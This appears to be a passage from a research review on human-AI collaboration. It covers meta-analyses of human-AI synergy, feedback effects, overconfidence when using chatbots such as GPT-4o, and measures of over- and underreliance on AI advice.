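| AI better alone | 249 | −0.53 | 0.73 |
| Human better alone | 121 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Making decisions | 336 | −0.27 | 0.65 |
| Creating content | 34 | 0.19 | 0.52 |

On average, human-AI combinations did worse than the better partner alone (95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07), so the experiments show no synergy on average. They do show augmentation, because the combinations did better than humans alone (0.53 to 0.74). This gain may be overestimated, since Vaccaro and colleagues found signs that journals favour studies reporting such gains. They found no such signs for synergy.

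The result depended most on whether the human or the AI was better alone. When the human was better, both comparisons are with the human, so the two figures in that row agree. The rows for who was better alone come from separate analyses of the two groups. The paper's main analysis estimates both groups together and gives −0.54 and 0.46 against the better partner.

Human-AI teams do worse on average than their better member, but the results vary a lot. Of the 315 effect sizes for decisions scored by accuracy, 140 (44%) were positive, meaning that the team beat its better member.

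### Fake reviews and birds

Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), who ran the fake-review experiment, also tested bird classification with the same interface, the same pool of participants and an equally accurate AI. With birds, people alone scored 81%, the AI alone scored 73%, and people with the AI scored 90%.

The 69% on fake reviews is what people would get by copying the AI on about 78% of reviews, chosen at random, and using their own judgment on the rest. Copying at random could not produce the 90% on birds, because it always gives a score between the person's and the AI's. The participants must have had some ability to tell which birds the AI had got wrong.

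Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. The results fit this, but none of the experiments isolated it as the cause. A habit of keeping one's own answer may also contribute. Humans made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems, and a person with this habit loses little when they are the better partner but a lot when the AI is. In an interview with MIT IDE, a research initiative on the digital economy, a researcher says that when an AI was very confident, fact-checkers did worse than it would have done alone. Some overrode it even when it gave a statement a 95% chance of being true. This habit can explain why some teams do worse than the better partner, but not why others do better than both.

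### Deciding, creating and dividing the work

Vaccaro and colleagues counted a task as creation if it involved an open-ended response, such as writing a summary or an image prompt. The average for creation tasks was positive and significantly higher than the average for decision tasks, but it was not significantly different from zero (−0.09 to 0.48). They think creation often mixes parts that need human insight with routine parts that an AI can fill in. In the decision tasks, the human and the AI usually each made the whole decision, and the human then made the final choice.

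If that explanation is right, dividing a decision into parts should help too. Only three of the experiments fixed a division of labour in advance, and their results differed.

| Experiment | Division of labour | Human alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues (2021) | Therapists correct the AI's analysis of a patient, and the AI then makes the assessment | 75% | 87% | 93% |
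| Hemmer and colleagues (2023) | The AI passes on images for which it expects the human to be more confident | 67% | 75% | 84% |
| Lai and colleagues (2022) | The AI drafts a summary and the human edits it | 5.8 of 7 | 4.7 of 7 | 5.5 of 7 |

In the first two experiments, the AI was the better partner and the teams still beat it, so synergy is possible even when the AI is stronger. In the third, a creation task, people wrote better summaries from scratch than by editing the AI's draft. Three experiments are too few to show that dividing the work is generally better.

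Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its output made no significant difference to synergy. Whether the participants were experts didn't matter either.

### Why the average does not describe 2026

The meta-analysis mostly covers systems built for one task, such as classifying images, screening baggage or predicting whether a defendant will reoffend. Deep-learning models account for 198 of the effect sizes and simpler statistical models for 107. In the other 65, the researchers only simulated an AI. The search period ended seven months after ChatGPT's release.

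According to Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information*, an early draft of the paper included experiments in which people wrote web pages with the language model GPT-3. The pairs worked more efficiently than either partner alone. One referee suspected that this advantage had already disappeared with GPT-4, which could code faster and better than many humans. Vaccaro and colleagues removed the experiments after another referee said they fit poorly with the rest of the paper.

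The average also depends on how often the AI was the better partner. Weighting the two separate results by their number of effect sizes reproduces it:

(249 × −0.53 + 121 × 0.39) / 370 = −0.23.

If the AI had been better in 90% of cases instead of 67%, the same calculation would give an average of −0.44. If it had been better in fewer than about 42%, the average would have been positive. The calculation changes only the mixture of tasks and assumes that people work with AI in the same way. As AI overtakes people on more tasks, the change in mixture alone would make the average more negative.

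The results by year moved the other way. The average against the better partner was −0.56 for papers from 2020, −0.47 for 2021, 0.01 for 2022 and 0.11 for the first half of 2023, though the last two figures are not distinguishable from zero. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers may have got better at designing experiments that produce synergy. Four years of studies on different tasks aren't enough to separate the effect of better design from changes in the AI, so extending the trend to 2026 would be a guess.

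### Which experiments the average includes

A Nature Human Behaviour referee objected that researchers tend to study tasks that AI does well. This tendency would make the average more negative, for the reason just given. The referee also argued that organizations keep humans involved in high-stakes work mainly to catch rare errors, since even an error rate of 0.1% can cripple a software system. In response, Vaccaro and colleagues added the argument described earlier for weighting errors by severity.

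Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined how all 74 studies were run. (This is not the tie-breaking study from the previous section.) Every effect size came from a laboratory or online experiment in which people did one task at a time. Participants typically had a single session, no practice and about 30 trials. The results therefore mostly describe people who have just started using an AI system, and may be weak evidence of how a radiologist performs after using one for two years.

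### Choosing the better partner in advance

Comparing a team with the better of its two partners assumes that someone could have picked that partner. In MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*, Vaccaro says many organizations struggle to pick the better one because they overestimate the systems they already have.

An organization that did not know which partner was better would have to use the same policy for every task. The human-AI combinations did better than always using humans by 0.64 and better than always using the AI by 0.30, although the second difference could be zero (−0.03 to 0.62). On average, the combinations did worse only than choosing the better partner for each task.

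But it is often easy to tell which partner is better. If an AI is right about 73% of reviews and people are right about 55%, a trial with 50 reviews each would put them in the right order about 97% of the time. In the bird task, where the scores were 73% and 81%, a trial of the same size would do so about 83% of the time. The baseline is therefore fair when the gap is large and there are cases with known answers. Otherwise, it is too strict.

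Picking the better partner after seeing the scores raises the baseline slightly, as it does when picking the best member of a human group. If two partners are equally good and each one's average score has a standard error of 2 points, the higher score will be about 1.1 points too high on average. This bias disappears when one partner is much better, so it can't explain losses like the one on fake reviews.

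### Feedback and learning

To use an AI well, people need to learn where it fails, which is hard if nobody tells them the right answers. Only 10 of the 74 studies gave participants this feedback during the main task. Berger and colleagues compared these studies with the rest, again measuring the human and AI together against the better of the two.

| | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
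| All studies | 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) |
| Studies with AI explanations | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) |

Across all the studies, the evidence that feedback matters is weak. Models that include an effect of feedback predict the data only 2.4 times as well as models that don't (a Bayes factor of 2.4). For studies that also explained the AI's output, the Bayes factor is 21. Without explanations, feedback made no detectable difference. Explanations may help only people who can check whether the AI tends to be right when it gives reasons of that kind. This could also be why Vaccaro and colleagues found no overall effect of explanations, if explanations helped in some studies and did harm in others.

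None of the studies assigned feedback at random, so something else about those ten could explain the result. The direction of the result stayed the same when Berger and colleagues accounted for each of Vaccaro's moderators in turn, but ten studies are too few to account for many moderators at once. Only 24 effect sizes combined feedback with explanations. In Berger and colleagues' list, at least 36 of the 98 effect sizes with feedback came from a single paper, Bansal and colleagues (2021).

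Three datasets that recorded each trial provide more direct evidence. Participants learned to follow an AI that outperformed them only when they had informative signals to learn from. Many jobs offer poor signals. For example, a bank may wait years to find out whether a borrower repays, and it never finds out whether the people it turned down would have repaid.

The reanalysis gives a good reason to run experiments that vary feedback, but the original average still correctly describes the experiments people had run.

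### Separating solo ability from ability with an AI

Averages across experiments don't show which people gain from an AI. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) used data from *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) to estimate two abilities for each of 667 people, one for working alone and one for working with an AI. Each participant answered three multiple-choice questions alone and then nine more with a chatbot, and earned 10 cents for each correct answer. The chatbot was either GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B, assigned at random. The 396 questions covered mathematics, physics and moral reasoning.

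Riedl and Weidmann used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates people's ability and the difficulty of questions together. In their model,

probability of a right answer alone = L(θ − β)

probability of a right answer with the AI = L(κ − β − γ),

where L(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability. The person's solo ability is θ and their ability with the AI is κ. The question's difficulty is β for someone working alone, and γ is the change in its difficulty when an AI is available.

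For example, a person with a solo ability of 0.5 has a 38% chance on a question of difficulty 1, because L(−0.5) = 0.38. If their ability with the AI is 1.5 and the AI makes the question easier by 0.2, their chance rises to L(0.7), or 67%.

The difference between a person's score with the AI and their solo score reflects both ability and luck in the questions they drew. The statistical model can separate the two because many people answered each question. Three solo answers give very little information about one person, so the model pulls individual estimates towards the average, and Riedl and Weidmann make claims only about the whole group.

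A statistical model that gave each person separate abilities for working alone and working with an AI predicted answers better than a model with one ability per person. The two abilities correlated at 0.34 overall, but at 0.64 among people who had answered six questions alone instead of three. By comparison, two separate measurements of solo ability correlated at 0.82. Working well with an AI therefore seems to be partly a separate skill, though it may overlap with solo ability more than the 0.34 correlation suggests.

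People with lower solo ability gained the most from working with an AI. Riedl and Weidmann report that it reduced the variance in ability by 59%, which corresponds to a drop of about 35% in the standard deviation. Part of this reduction arises because people who already got most questions right had little room to improve.

### Is their synergy a gain over the human or over the better partner?

Riedl and Weidmann report synergy of 24 percentage points with GPT-4o and 16 with Llama, but these figures are gains over the human alone, which Vaccaro and colleagues call augmentation. Riedl and Weidmann's page for the 2025 version gave larger gains of 29 and 23 points.

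Comparing the same gains with each partner's solo score gives a rough measure of synergy.

| | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Human alone | 55.5% | 55.5% |
| AI alone | 71% | 39% |
| Gain over the human | 24 points | 16 points |
| Approximate gain over the better partner | 8 points | 16 points |

By this measure, both kinds of team showed synergy, but the result for GPT-4o depends on how one tests the AI alone. Chang and colleagues first had the models answer with a single letter, as many standard tests do. They then gave the models the full question and didn't restrict the reply, so a model could work through the problem before answering. GPT-4o alone did significantly better on the mathematics questions in this second test than people working with it. People still did better with GPT-4o than without it, so in mathematics there was augmentation but no synergy.

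A chatbot user may paraphrase a question or leave out some of the answer options, which gives the model less information than it had in the solo test. Users can also catch the model's mistakes, which helps more when the model makes many, as Llama did. The unrestricted test is the fairer baseline for most purposes, because someone who wanted the AI to do the whole task could paste in the question.

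Riedl and Weidmann offer further evidence that people were not just copying the AI. On questions the AI could not solve alone, people did better with it than without it, by 0.80 on the statistical model's scale. That would raise a person's chance of being right from 40% to about 60%. On questions that both partners would probably get wrong, the teams beat the more accurate partner by 4.6 points (0.9 to 8.1).

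These results would be convincing if the AI also got these questions wrong in the chats. But a model that fails a question in a solo test may answer it correctly in a conversation, especially if the solo test restricted its reply. The person could then have copied a right answer to a question counted as one the AI can't solve. Checking what the AI told each user would settle this better than relying on its solo score.

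The same problem affects Riedl and Weidmann's comparison with data from Bansal and colleagues, in which 1,621 people received fixed AI advice and could not reply to it. On every question the AI got wrong, people with the AI did worse than people alone. Riedl and Weidmann conclude that conversation produces gains that one-way advice does not. However, Bansal's participants saw wrong advice on those questions, while the chatbot users may not have. The tasks and AI systems also differed.

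Their reanalysis raises a separate doubt about Bansal's results. In the original data, teams did better on average than either partner alone. When Riedl and Weidmann treated the questions as a sample from a larger set, this result held for two tasks on judging the sentiment of reviews, but not for questions from a law-school admission test. An experiment with many participants but few questions can show synergy on those questions without showing that it would appear on others.

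### Perspective-taking

Riedl and Weidmann also looked for what makes someone good at working with an AI. Research on human teams suggested theory of mind, the ability to reason about what others know, believe and want. The c-factor studies tested a similar ability with photographs of eyes. Riedl and Weidmann instead had GPT-4.1 rate each person's messages to the chatbot from 0 to 5 for signs of theory of mind, such as giving the AI context it lacked, asking it to justify an answer or pointing out a possible mistake.

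People rated higher on perspective-taking did better with the AI, but the ratings did not reliably predict how well they did alone. The evidence that the ratings mattered more with the AI than alone was weak at first (estimate 0.65, interval 0.02 to 1.26). It was stronger (1.53, interval 0.48 to 2.57) for a narrower rating that counted only reasoning about knowledge and beliefs and ignored signs of rapport, such as greetings. The AI's replies were also better when a person's messages showed more perspective-taking than usual for that person, which a fixed trait such as experience with chatbots can't explain.

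A simpler explanation is that clear, complete messages get better replies, whether or not the writer is thinking about what the AI knows. Riedl and Weidmann accounted for the length, vocabulary and spelling of the messages, but these are crude measures of clarity. GPT-4.1 also rated the quality of the replies, so any bias it has toward a certain style of conversation could affect both ratings. Riedl and Weidmann didn't randomly assign people to practise perspective-taking, and they say they can't establish that it causes better results.

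### Results with newer models

GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B both date from 2024, so even the *ChatBench* data describe models well behind those of late 2026. Combining people's answers with those of the newer GPT-5-mini, as described in the previous section, brought no clear gain over the AI alone, but those people did not work with the AI. *Searching for Synergy in Shared Workspace Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) examined 1,482 team data-analysis sessions and found that adding relevant collaborators could lower performance when a team had no structure for coordinating them. The human collaborators were simulated, so this is evidence about coordination more than about people.

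Many studies of productivity, including field experiments, can't test for synergy because they never run the AI alone.

The sign of the effect has therefore gone from clearly negative in the studies of 2020 and 2021 to uncertain. As models improve, a person has less room to raise the team's accuracy, as the previous section showed, and can also lower it more. Suppose an AI is right 98% of the time and a person 70%. If the person replaces the AI's answer with their own on one question in ten, without knowing which ones it got wrong, the team's accuracy falls by almost 3 percentage points.

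## Confidence that rises faster than accuracy

If an AI raises people's confidence more than their accuracy, they could check its answers too little, even though they get more questions right.

### Logic questions with ChatGPT

In a journal paper published in February 2026, Fernandes and colleagues gave 246 people 20 logic questions from the US Law School Admission Test. Participants had to prompt ChatGPT (GPT-4o) at least once before answering. They rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100 and, at the end, estimated how many questions they had got right.

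| | Right answers out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Earlier sample of 3,543 people without AI | 9.45 |
| People with GPT-4o | 12.98 |
| GPT-4o alone, average of 100 runs | 13.65 |
| Score that people with GPT-4o thought they had | 16.50 |

The participants showed augmentation but not synergy, and they overestimated their score by 3.5 questions. Their confidence averaged 82% on right answers and 77% on wrong ones, or about 81% when weighted by how often they were right and wrong. They got 65% of the answers right, so they were overconfident by about 16 percentage points.

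Confidence also distinguished poorly between right and wrong answers, with an AUC of 0.62. For a participant with 13 right and 7 wrong answers, this means that the right answer has the higher confidence in about 56 of the 91 possible pairs of one right and one wrong answer, compared with 45 or 46 by chance. If confidence follows a bell curve for both kinds of answer, rechecking the seven least confident answers would find 3.2 of the seven errors on average, while rechecking seven at random would find 2.5.

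Participants may have had little to base their confidence on, since someone who pastes in a question and accepts the reply learns little about whether it is right. In *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, an Aalto University news article about the research, the team says most users rarely prompted ChatGPT more than once per question. The average was 2.4 prompts, so some people must have prompted it much more often, but about three quarters of all prompts were close copies of the question text.

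People who rated their technical understanding of AI higher overestimated their scores slightly more, with a correlation of about 0.2.

Aalto University also reports that AI makes the Dunning-Kruger effect vanish. This is the tendency of the weakest performers to overestimate themselves the most. The raw scores don't look like that. The lowest-scoring group averaged 10.8 and believed they had 15.3, an overestimate of 4.5, while the top group scored 16 and overestimated by only 1.7. The claim comes from a statistical model that separates a bias shared by everyone from poor self-knowledge among weaker performers. With the AI, the shared bias was enough to explain the pattern. (People who score 16 out of 20 can't overestimate by more than 4, so some difference between the groups is unavoidable.)

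### How much people overestimate themselves without an AI

People also overrate themselves without AI, so none of this shows that the AI caused the overestimation. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked 90 students 30 two-choice questions on subjects such as physics and probability. Without AI, the students were right 47% of the time and 64.3% confident, a gap of 17 points. The researchers had chosen questions that people tend to get wrong, and on hard questions confidence usually falls less than accuracy.

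The second study by Fernandes and colleagues had its own group without AI. Of the 452 participants, 245 used GPT-4o and 207 did not, and everyone could earn extra money by estimating their score accurately.

| | Without AI | With AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers out of 20 | 9.71 | 13.31 | +3.60 |
| Estimated right answers | 13.62 | 17.13 | +3.51 |
| Overestimate | 3.91 | 3.82 | −0.09 |
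| Average confidence per answer | 75.2% | 84.8% | +9.6 points |
| Overconfidence gap | 26.7 points | 18.3 points | −8.4 points |
| AUC (discrimination) | 0.61 | 0.62 | +0.01 |

(The average confidence figures again combine the ratings for right and wrong answers in proportion to how often each occurred.)

The two groups overestimated their scores by almost the same amount. With the AI, confidence in individual answers rose less than accuracy did (about 10 points versus 18), so the overconfidence gap shrank. Discrimination, meaning how well confidence separated correct answers from incorrect ones, hardly changed.

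The first study had seemed to show the opposite. Its statistical model put the bias of AI users at about twice that of the earlier unaided sample (0.45 against 0.23). But that sample came from a different research project, which offered no reward for accurate estimates. In the second study, the researchers ran both groups themselves, and the bias was 0.63 with the AI and 0.75 without it, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026), a review of research on AI and self-assessment, uses the first study to illustrate a gap that widens with AI, but the second study doesn't support that claim.

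AI users still acknowledged a smaller share of their errors. People without the AI made 10.3 errors on average and thought they had made 6.4, or 62% of the actual number. People with the AI made 6.7 and thought they had made 2.9, or 43%. Whether the AI made self-assessment worse therefore depends on whether we measure how far people misjudged their scores or what share of their errors they acknowledged. Someone deciding how much work to recheck would care about both.

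### Planted errors

GPT-4o made its own mistakes in those studies, so the researchers couldn't separate its influence from the difficulty of the questions, because a question that GPT-4o gets wrong may also be hard for people. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, controlled the AI's errors. Across three experiments, 1,372 people answered seven puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents.

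Study 1 had 121 people work alone and let another 238 consult GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the model give the right answer to about half of the puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer with a confident explanation to the rest.

People consulted the AI on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. The accuracy figures below include puzzles where people could have consulted the AI but didn't.

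| | Accuracy | Confidence | Overconfidence gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 45.8% | 65.3% | 19.5 points |
| With AI, right answer available | 71.0% | – | – |
| With AI, wrong answer available | 31.5% | – | – |
| With AI, average | about 51% | 77.0% | about 26 points |

(The participants gave one overall confidence rating at the end, so confidence can't be split by whether the AI was right.)

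Here confidence rose by 11.7 points while average accuracy rose by only about 5.5, which widened the overconfidence gap by about 6 points. People who happened to receive more wrong answers from the AI were hardly less confident, as each extra wrong answer lowered their rating by an estimated 1.1 points, which was not significantly different from zero. Yet one more wrong answer out of seven is a substantial drop in the AI's quality. Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting AI answers with little scrutiny.

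In Study 2, a 30-second limit per puzzle lowered accuracy, but this pattern persisted. Study 3 tested whether money and feedback would weaken it. Some of its 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned after every puzzle whether they had been right. The others got neither. Everyone also answered one puzzle without the AI.

| | No incentives or feedback | Incentives and feedback |
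|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without AI | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Accuracy when the AI was right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |
| Right advice followed, when consulted | 87.6% | 92.2% |
| Wrong advice rejected, when consulted | 20.0% | 42.3% |

With incentives and feedback, people rejected wrong advice more than twice as often and followed right advice slightly more often, so they became better at telling the two apart rather than just more suspicious. They still followed most of the wrong advice. They also improved by 22 points on the puzzle without the AI, so much of the benefit may have come from thinking harder about the puzzles rather than from learning about the AI. The experiment can't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback because the same people got both.

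In Study 3, people rated their confidence in every answer before getting any feedback. Their confidence averaged 82.2% when the AI was available and 77.5% when it wasn't. A 10-point increase in confidence went with 22% higher odds of being right, which would raise a 60% chance to about 65%. But people were about as confident when the AI was wrong as when it was right.

The overconfidence gap changed much less in Study 3 than in Study 1. Across both groups, accuracy was about 53% without the AI and 56% with it, so the gaps were about 25 and 26 points. Either it matters how people are asked about their confidence, or the extra overconfidence in Study 1 was partly specific to that experiment. People who give one rating at the end may be reporting a general impression of having had good help, while rating each answer makes them think about the puzzle in front of them.

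### Why people become more confident

Shaw and Nave suggest that people treat an AI's fluent, assured answers as authoritative and so feel less need to examine them. Their experiments didn't vary how fluent the answers were, so they can't test this explanation directly.

The AI's confidence could mislead its users. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models stated an average confidence of 88% in answers that were right 79% of the time. A person who copied both the answers and the confidence would be overconfident by the same 9 points. Koch describes an experiment by Li and colleagues (2025) in which people's confidence in their own judgments followed the confidence an AI expressed, and the effect continued after the AI was gone.

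There is better evidence on the length of explanations. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 people questions with answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o mini. The participants estimated the chance that each answer was right. The researchers also calculated each model's implicit confidence, which the participants never saw.

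The models' implicit confidence separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with AUCs of 0.75 to 0.78. People who read the models' ordinary explanations achieved an AUC of only about 0.6. The models therefore had useful information about which answers were doubtful, but their explanations conveyed little of it to readers.

In another experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanations and how sure they sounded. Long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones 24 to 34. The shortest version had about nine words and gave only the answer and how sure the model was. People were most confident after long explanations and least after the shortest version. But the AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the shortest version, so the extra words didn't help people spot wrong answers.

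Wording also strongly affected people's confidence. They were less confident in an answer that began with "I am not sure" than in one that began with "I am sure". Both calibration and discrimination improved when the analysis included only cases where the wording happened to match the model's implicit confidence. This is encouraging for designers because it means people use accurate expressions of doubt.

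However, better-informed confidence did not lead to better answers. In the multiple-choice experiments, people chose their own answer after reading the model's, and they agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they switched to a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right in 39% of those cases. Knowing that an answer is doubtful helps only if people know a better one, can look it up or can leave the question open.

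These participants rated the AI's answer, not their own work. Most then adopted that answer, so whatever made them trust it probably also made them confident in their own final choice.

A different explanation, which Shaw and Nave propose but didn't measure, is that users may come to believe the AI's reasoning is their own. There is a precedent in three studies where looking things up online inflated people's confidence in their own knowledge (cited in Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch, 2025, *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*).

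The logic-question data allow a rough test, because Fernandes and colleagues also asked participants in their first study how well they and the AI would each do alone.

| | Estimate before the task | Estimate after the task | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person with AI | 15.96 | 16.50 | 12.98 |
| AI alone | 16.54 | 17.74 | 13.65 |
| Person without AI | 11.64 | 11.61 | 9.45 (earlier sample) |

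If people had mistaken the AI's work for their own, their estimate of what they could do alone should have risen after 20 questions with its help. It stayed the same. Their estimate of the AI rose by 1.2 questions, and they thought it would have scored higher alone than with them. A simpler explanation fits these numbers: people thought GPT-4o was better than it was, relied on it, and so overestimated their joint score. They overrated the AI by 4.1 questions and the combination by 3.5. (Some people entered impossible scores above 20 for the AI, but the average was also about 18 in the groups with no sign of such entries.)

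The explanation may still hold for some people. Thirty-one participants described ChatGPT as a partner, using phrases such as "we did this", and they overestimated their scores by 5.1 questions. The 145 who described heavy reliance on it overestimated theirs by 3.8. The partner group is small, so this difference is only weak evidence.

Colombatto and colleagues tested self-confidence more directly by assigning advice at random. They asked 300 people to plan four events, such as a dinner party and a camping trip. About half saw advice from GPT-4 for the second and third events. Everyone rated their confidence in themselves and in the AI before and after each plan.

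The paper concludes that receiving advice boosts people's confidence in themselves, but its results show no overall difference in self-confidence between people who received advice and people who didn't (p = 0.999). Earlier confidence predicted later confidence less strongly in the group with advice (a slope of 0.68 against 0.79), which suggests that the advice brought people's self-confidence closer together. Confidence in the AI did rise. On the fourth event, which everyone planned without help, people who had received advice earlier were no more confident in themselves than the rest.

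People who copied more of the advice were more confident in themselves afterwards, which fits the idea that they counted the AI's work as their own. But the amount of copying wasn't randomly assigned, so people who liked the advice may have both copied more of it and felt better about their plans.

On present evidence, overconfidence comes more from overrating the AI than from overrating oneself. People who overrate the AI need information about how often it is wrong, while those who mistake its work for their own need practice or tests without it.

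### When higher confidence does harm

It can be reasonable to become more confident when working with an AI. People who would get 49% of questions right alone, and who copy from a source that gets 68% right, should be more confident in the copied answers. It matters whether the increase is larger than the AI's record justifies, and whether people then do something they shouldn't, such as skipping a check.

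The puzzles in Shaw and Nave's experiments exaggerate the first problem, because a chatbot that gives a persuasive wrong answer half the time is worse than most people have reason to expect. Shaw and Nave themselves note that deferring to a better system can be the best thing to do. Their Study 1 figures make it possible to estimate what would happen with a more reliable AI. If people keep consulting and following it as they did, their accuracy will be

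31.5% + 39.5% × (share of puzzles the AI gets right).

The next table assumes that their confidence also stays at 77%.

| AI is right on | Accuracy with AI | Overconfidence gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0% of puzzles | 31.5% | 45.5 points |
| 50% (the experiment) | 51% | 26 points |
| 66% | 58% | 19 points |
| 90% | 67% | 10 points |
| 100% | 71% | 6 points |

At an AI accuracy of about 66%, the gap is the same as for people working alone. Above that level, the AI makes people less overconfident, although they are no better at spotting its errors. Confidence would probably rise a little as the wrong answers disappeared. At the estimated 1.1 points per wrong answer, the gap with a perfect AI would be about 10 points instead of 6, still only half the gap without AI.

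Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro studied the other extreme, AI advice that is almost always wrong, in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026). Across five experiments, they asked 3,132 people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. Models trained mostly on text tend to make up answers to such questions. Participants could always decline to answer.

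In the experiment that measured confidence, where no money was at stake, people with no AI got 28% of the questions right and were 29.6% confident on average. With the AI, they got 10% right and were 75.9% confident. The share of questions they declined to answer fell from 17% to 1%.

This experiment also shows how misplaced confidence can cost people money. Other participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer, so answering paid off on average only if the chance of being right was above 50%. People without the AI were right on 33% of the questions and declined 21%, so they would lose about 8 cents on average over six questions. People with the AI were right on 17% and declined only 2%, so they would lose about 38 cents.

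Marcoccia and colleagues chose these questions to separate people's behaviour from sensible trust in a good source, and say that following AI advice is usually rational. The questions would work less well with better models. When the researchers tested GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three failed on the hardest question but often got the others right. If a model got three quarters of such questions right, a person who behaved exactly as people did in the experiment, copying its answers with 76% confidence, would be well calibrated on average.

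On the logic questions, too, a smaller overconfidence gap with newer models is not evidence that people have learned to judge AI answers better. People with GPT-4o believed they had about 17 of the 20 answers right. If they got 19 right with a newer model and still believed they had 17, they would be underestimating themselves.

Discrimination would still matter, because a more accurate model leaves fewer errors to find among more right answers. Suppose a team gets 19 of 20 answers right and its confidence still has an AUC of 0.62. Under the same bell-curve assumption, rechecking the five least confident answers would catch the one error about 39% of the time, compared with 25% for five answers chosen at random.

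### Individuals and groups

In all of these experiments, people worked alone with an AI. No group had to agree on a confidence rating, as the three colleagues did in the invented case at the start. The Zurich estimation experiment by Lorenz and colleagues had groups, but each student rated their own certainty after seeing the others' estimates.

A group's confidence could be higher or lower than that of its individual members. For example, one member might know that an AI answer is wrong and persuade the others to doubt it. The group would then be less confident in the wrong answer, an effect that no experiment on individuals could detect.

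The opposite could happen if members treat each other's confidence as separate evidence. Suppose three people read the same AI answer to a question with two options, and each becomes 85% confident in it, although the AI is right only 67% of the time. If they had reached that confidence independently, they would be justified in combining it:

0.85³ / (0.85³ + 0.15³) = 0.995.

But all three relied on the same AI, so the group would be more than 99% confident in an answer with a 67% chance of being right.

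## When people follow AI advice too much or too little

People who overrate an AI can give up a right answer for a wrong one, and those who underrate it can turn down advice that would have corrected them. Researchers measure both errors by recording a person's answer before and after showing them the AI's advice.

If a person's first answer matches the AI's advice, the person has nothing to accept or reject. If the two differ on a yes-or-no question, exactly one is right, and the person can either keep their answer or switch, so there are four possible outcomes.

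| | First answer wrong, advice right | First answer right, advice wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person switches to the advice | Error corrected | Overreliance |
| Person keeps the first answer | Underreliance | Bad advice rejected |

The underreliance rate is how often people keep a wrong first answer when the advice is right. The overreliance rate is how often they drop a right first answer when the advice is wrong.

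A person can agree with the AI without relying on it too much. In the invented example where the human and the AI answered separately, the human got 70 of 100 questions right and the AI got 80. They disagreed on 26, and the AI was right on 18 of those. Suppose two people each start with that human's answers, see the AI's, and switch to the AI's answer on 16 questions.

| | Person A | Person B |
|---|---|---|
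| Final answers that match the AI's | 90 | 90 |
| Switches to right advice | 16 of 18 | 8 of 18 |
| Switches to wrong advice | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Underreliance rate | 11% | 56% |
| Overreliance rate | 0% | 100% |
| Final right answers | 86 | 70 |

Both end up agreeing with the AI 90% of the time, but A beats the AI and B gains nothing from it.

Measuring how much people rely on advice requires knowing what they would have answered without it, so their first answer matters. Participants in Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiment followed 80% of the wrong advice they consulted, but some of them would have chosen the tempting wrong answer anyway.

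Even an ideal decision-maker would sometimes accept wrong advice and sometimes reject correct advice. If the AI's answer has a 60% chance of being right and yours has a 40% chance, switching is the better choice, but the AI's answer will still be wrong four times in ten.

### Expert quiz teams with two AIs

*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied two quiz tournaments in which 23 experienced players formed nine teams. Before each round, every team picked two AI teammates from a pool of 16, built on models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On 1,440 questions, the study recorded the answer the players first agreed on and the final answer they chose after seeing each AI's answer, confidence score and explanation.

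The teams' first answers were right 42.6% of the time, and their final answers 81.4%. A randomly chosen AI teammate was right 59.2% of the time, and a team that always picked the right AI answer when at least one AI had it would have scored 77.5%. The question writers looked for topics where people and AI have different weaknesses, so this is a favourable test. The teams also had extra time to think before their final answer, and no comparison group had that time without the AI.

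Gor and colleagues report that teams missed 3.7% of their opportunities to adopt a right AI answer and gave up 1.5% of their own right answers for wrong AI ones. (In their preprint, Gor and colleagues gave 3.9% and 1.7%.)

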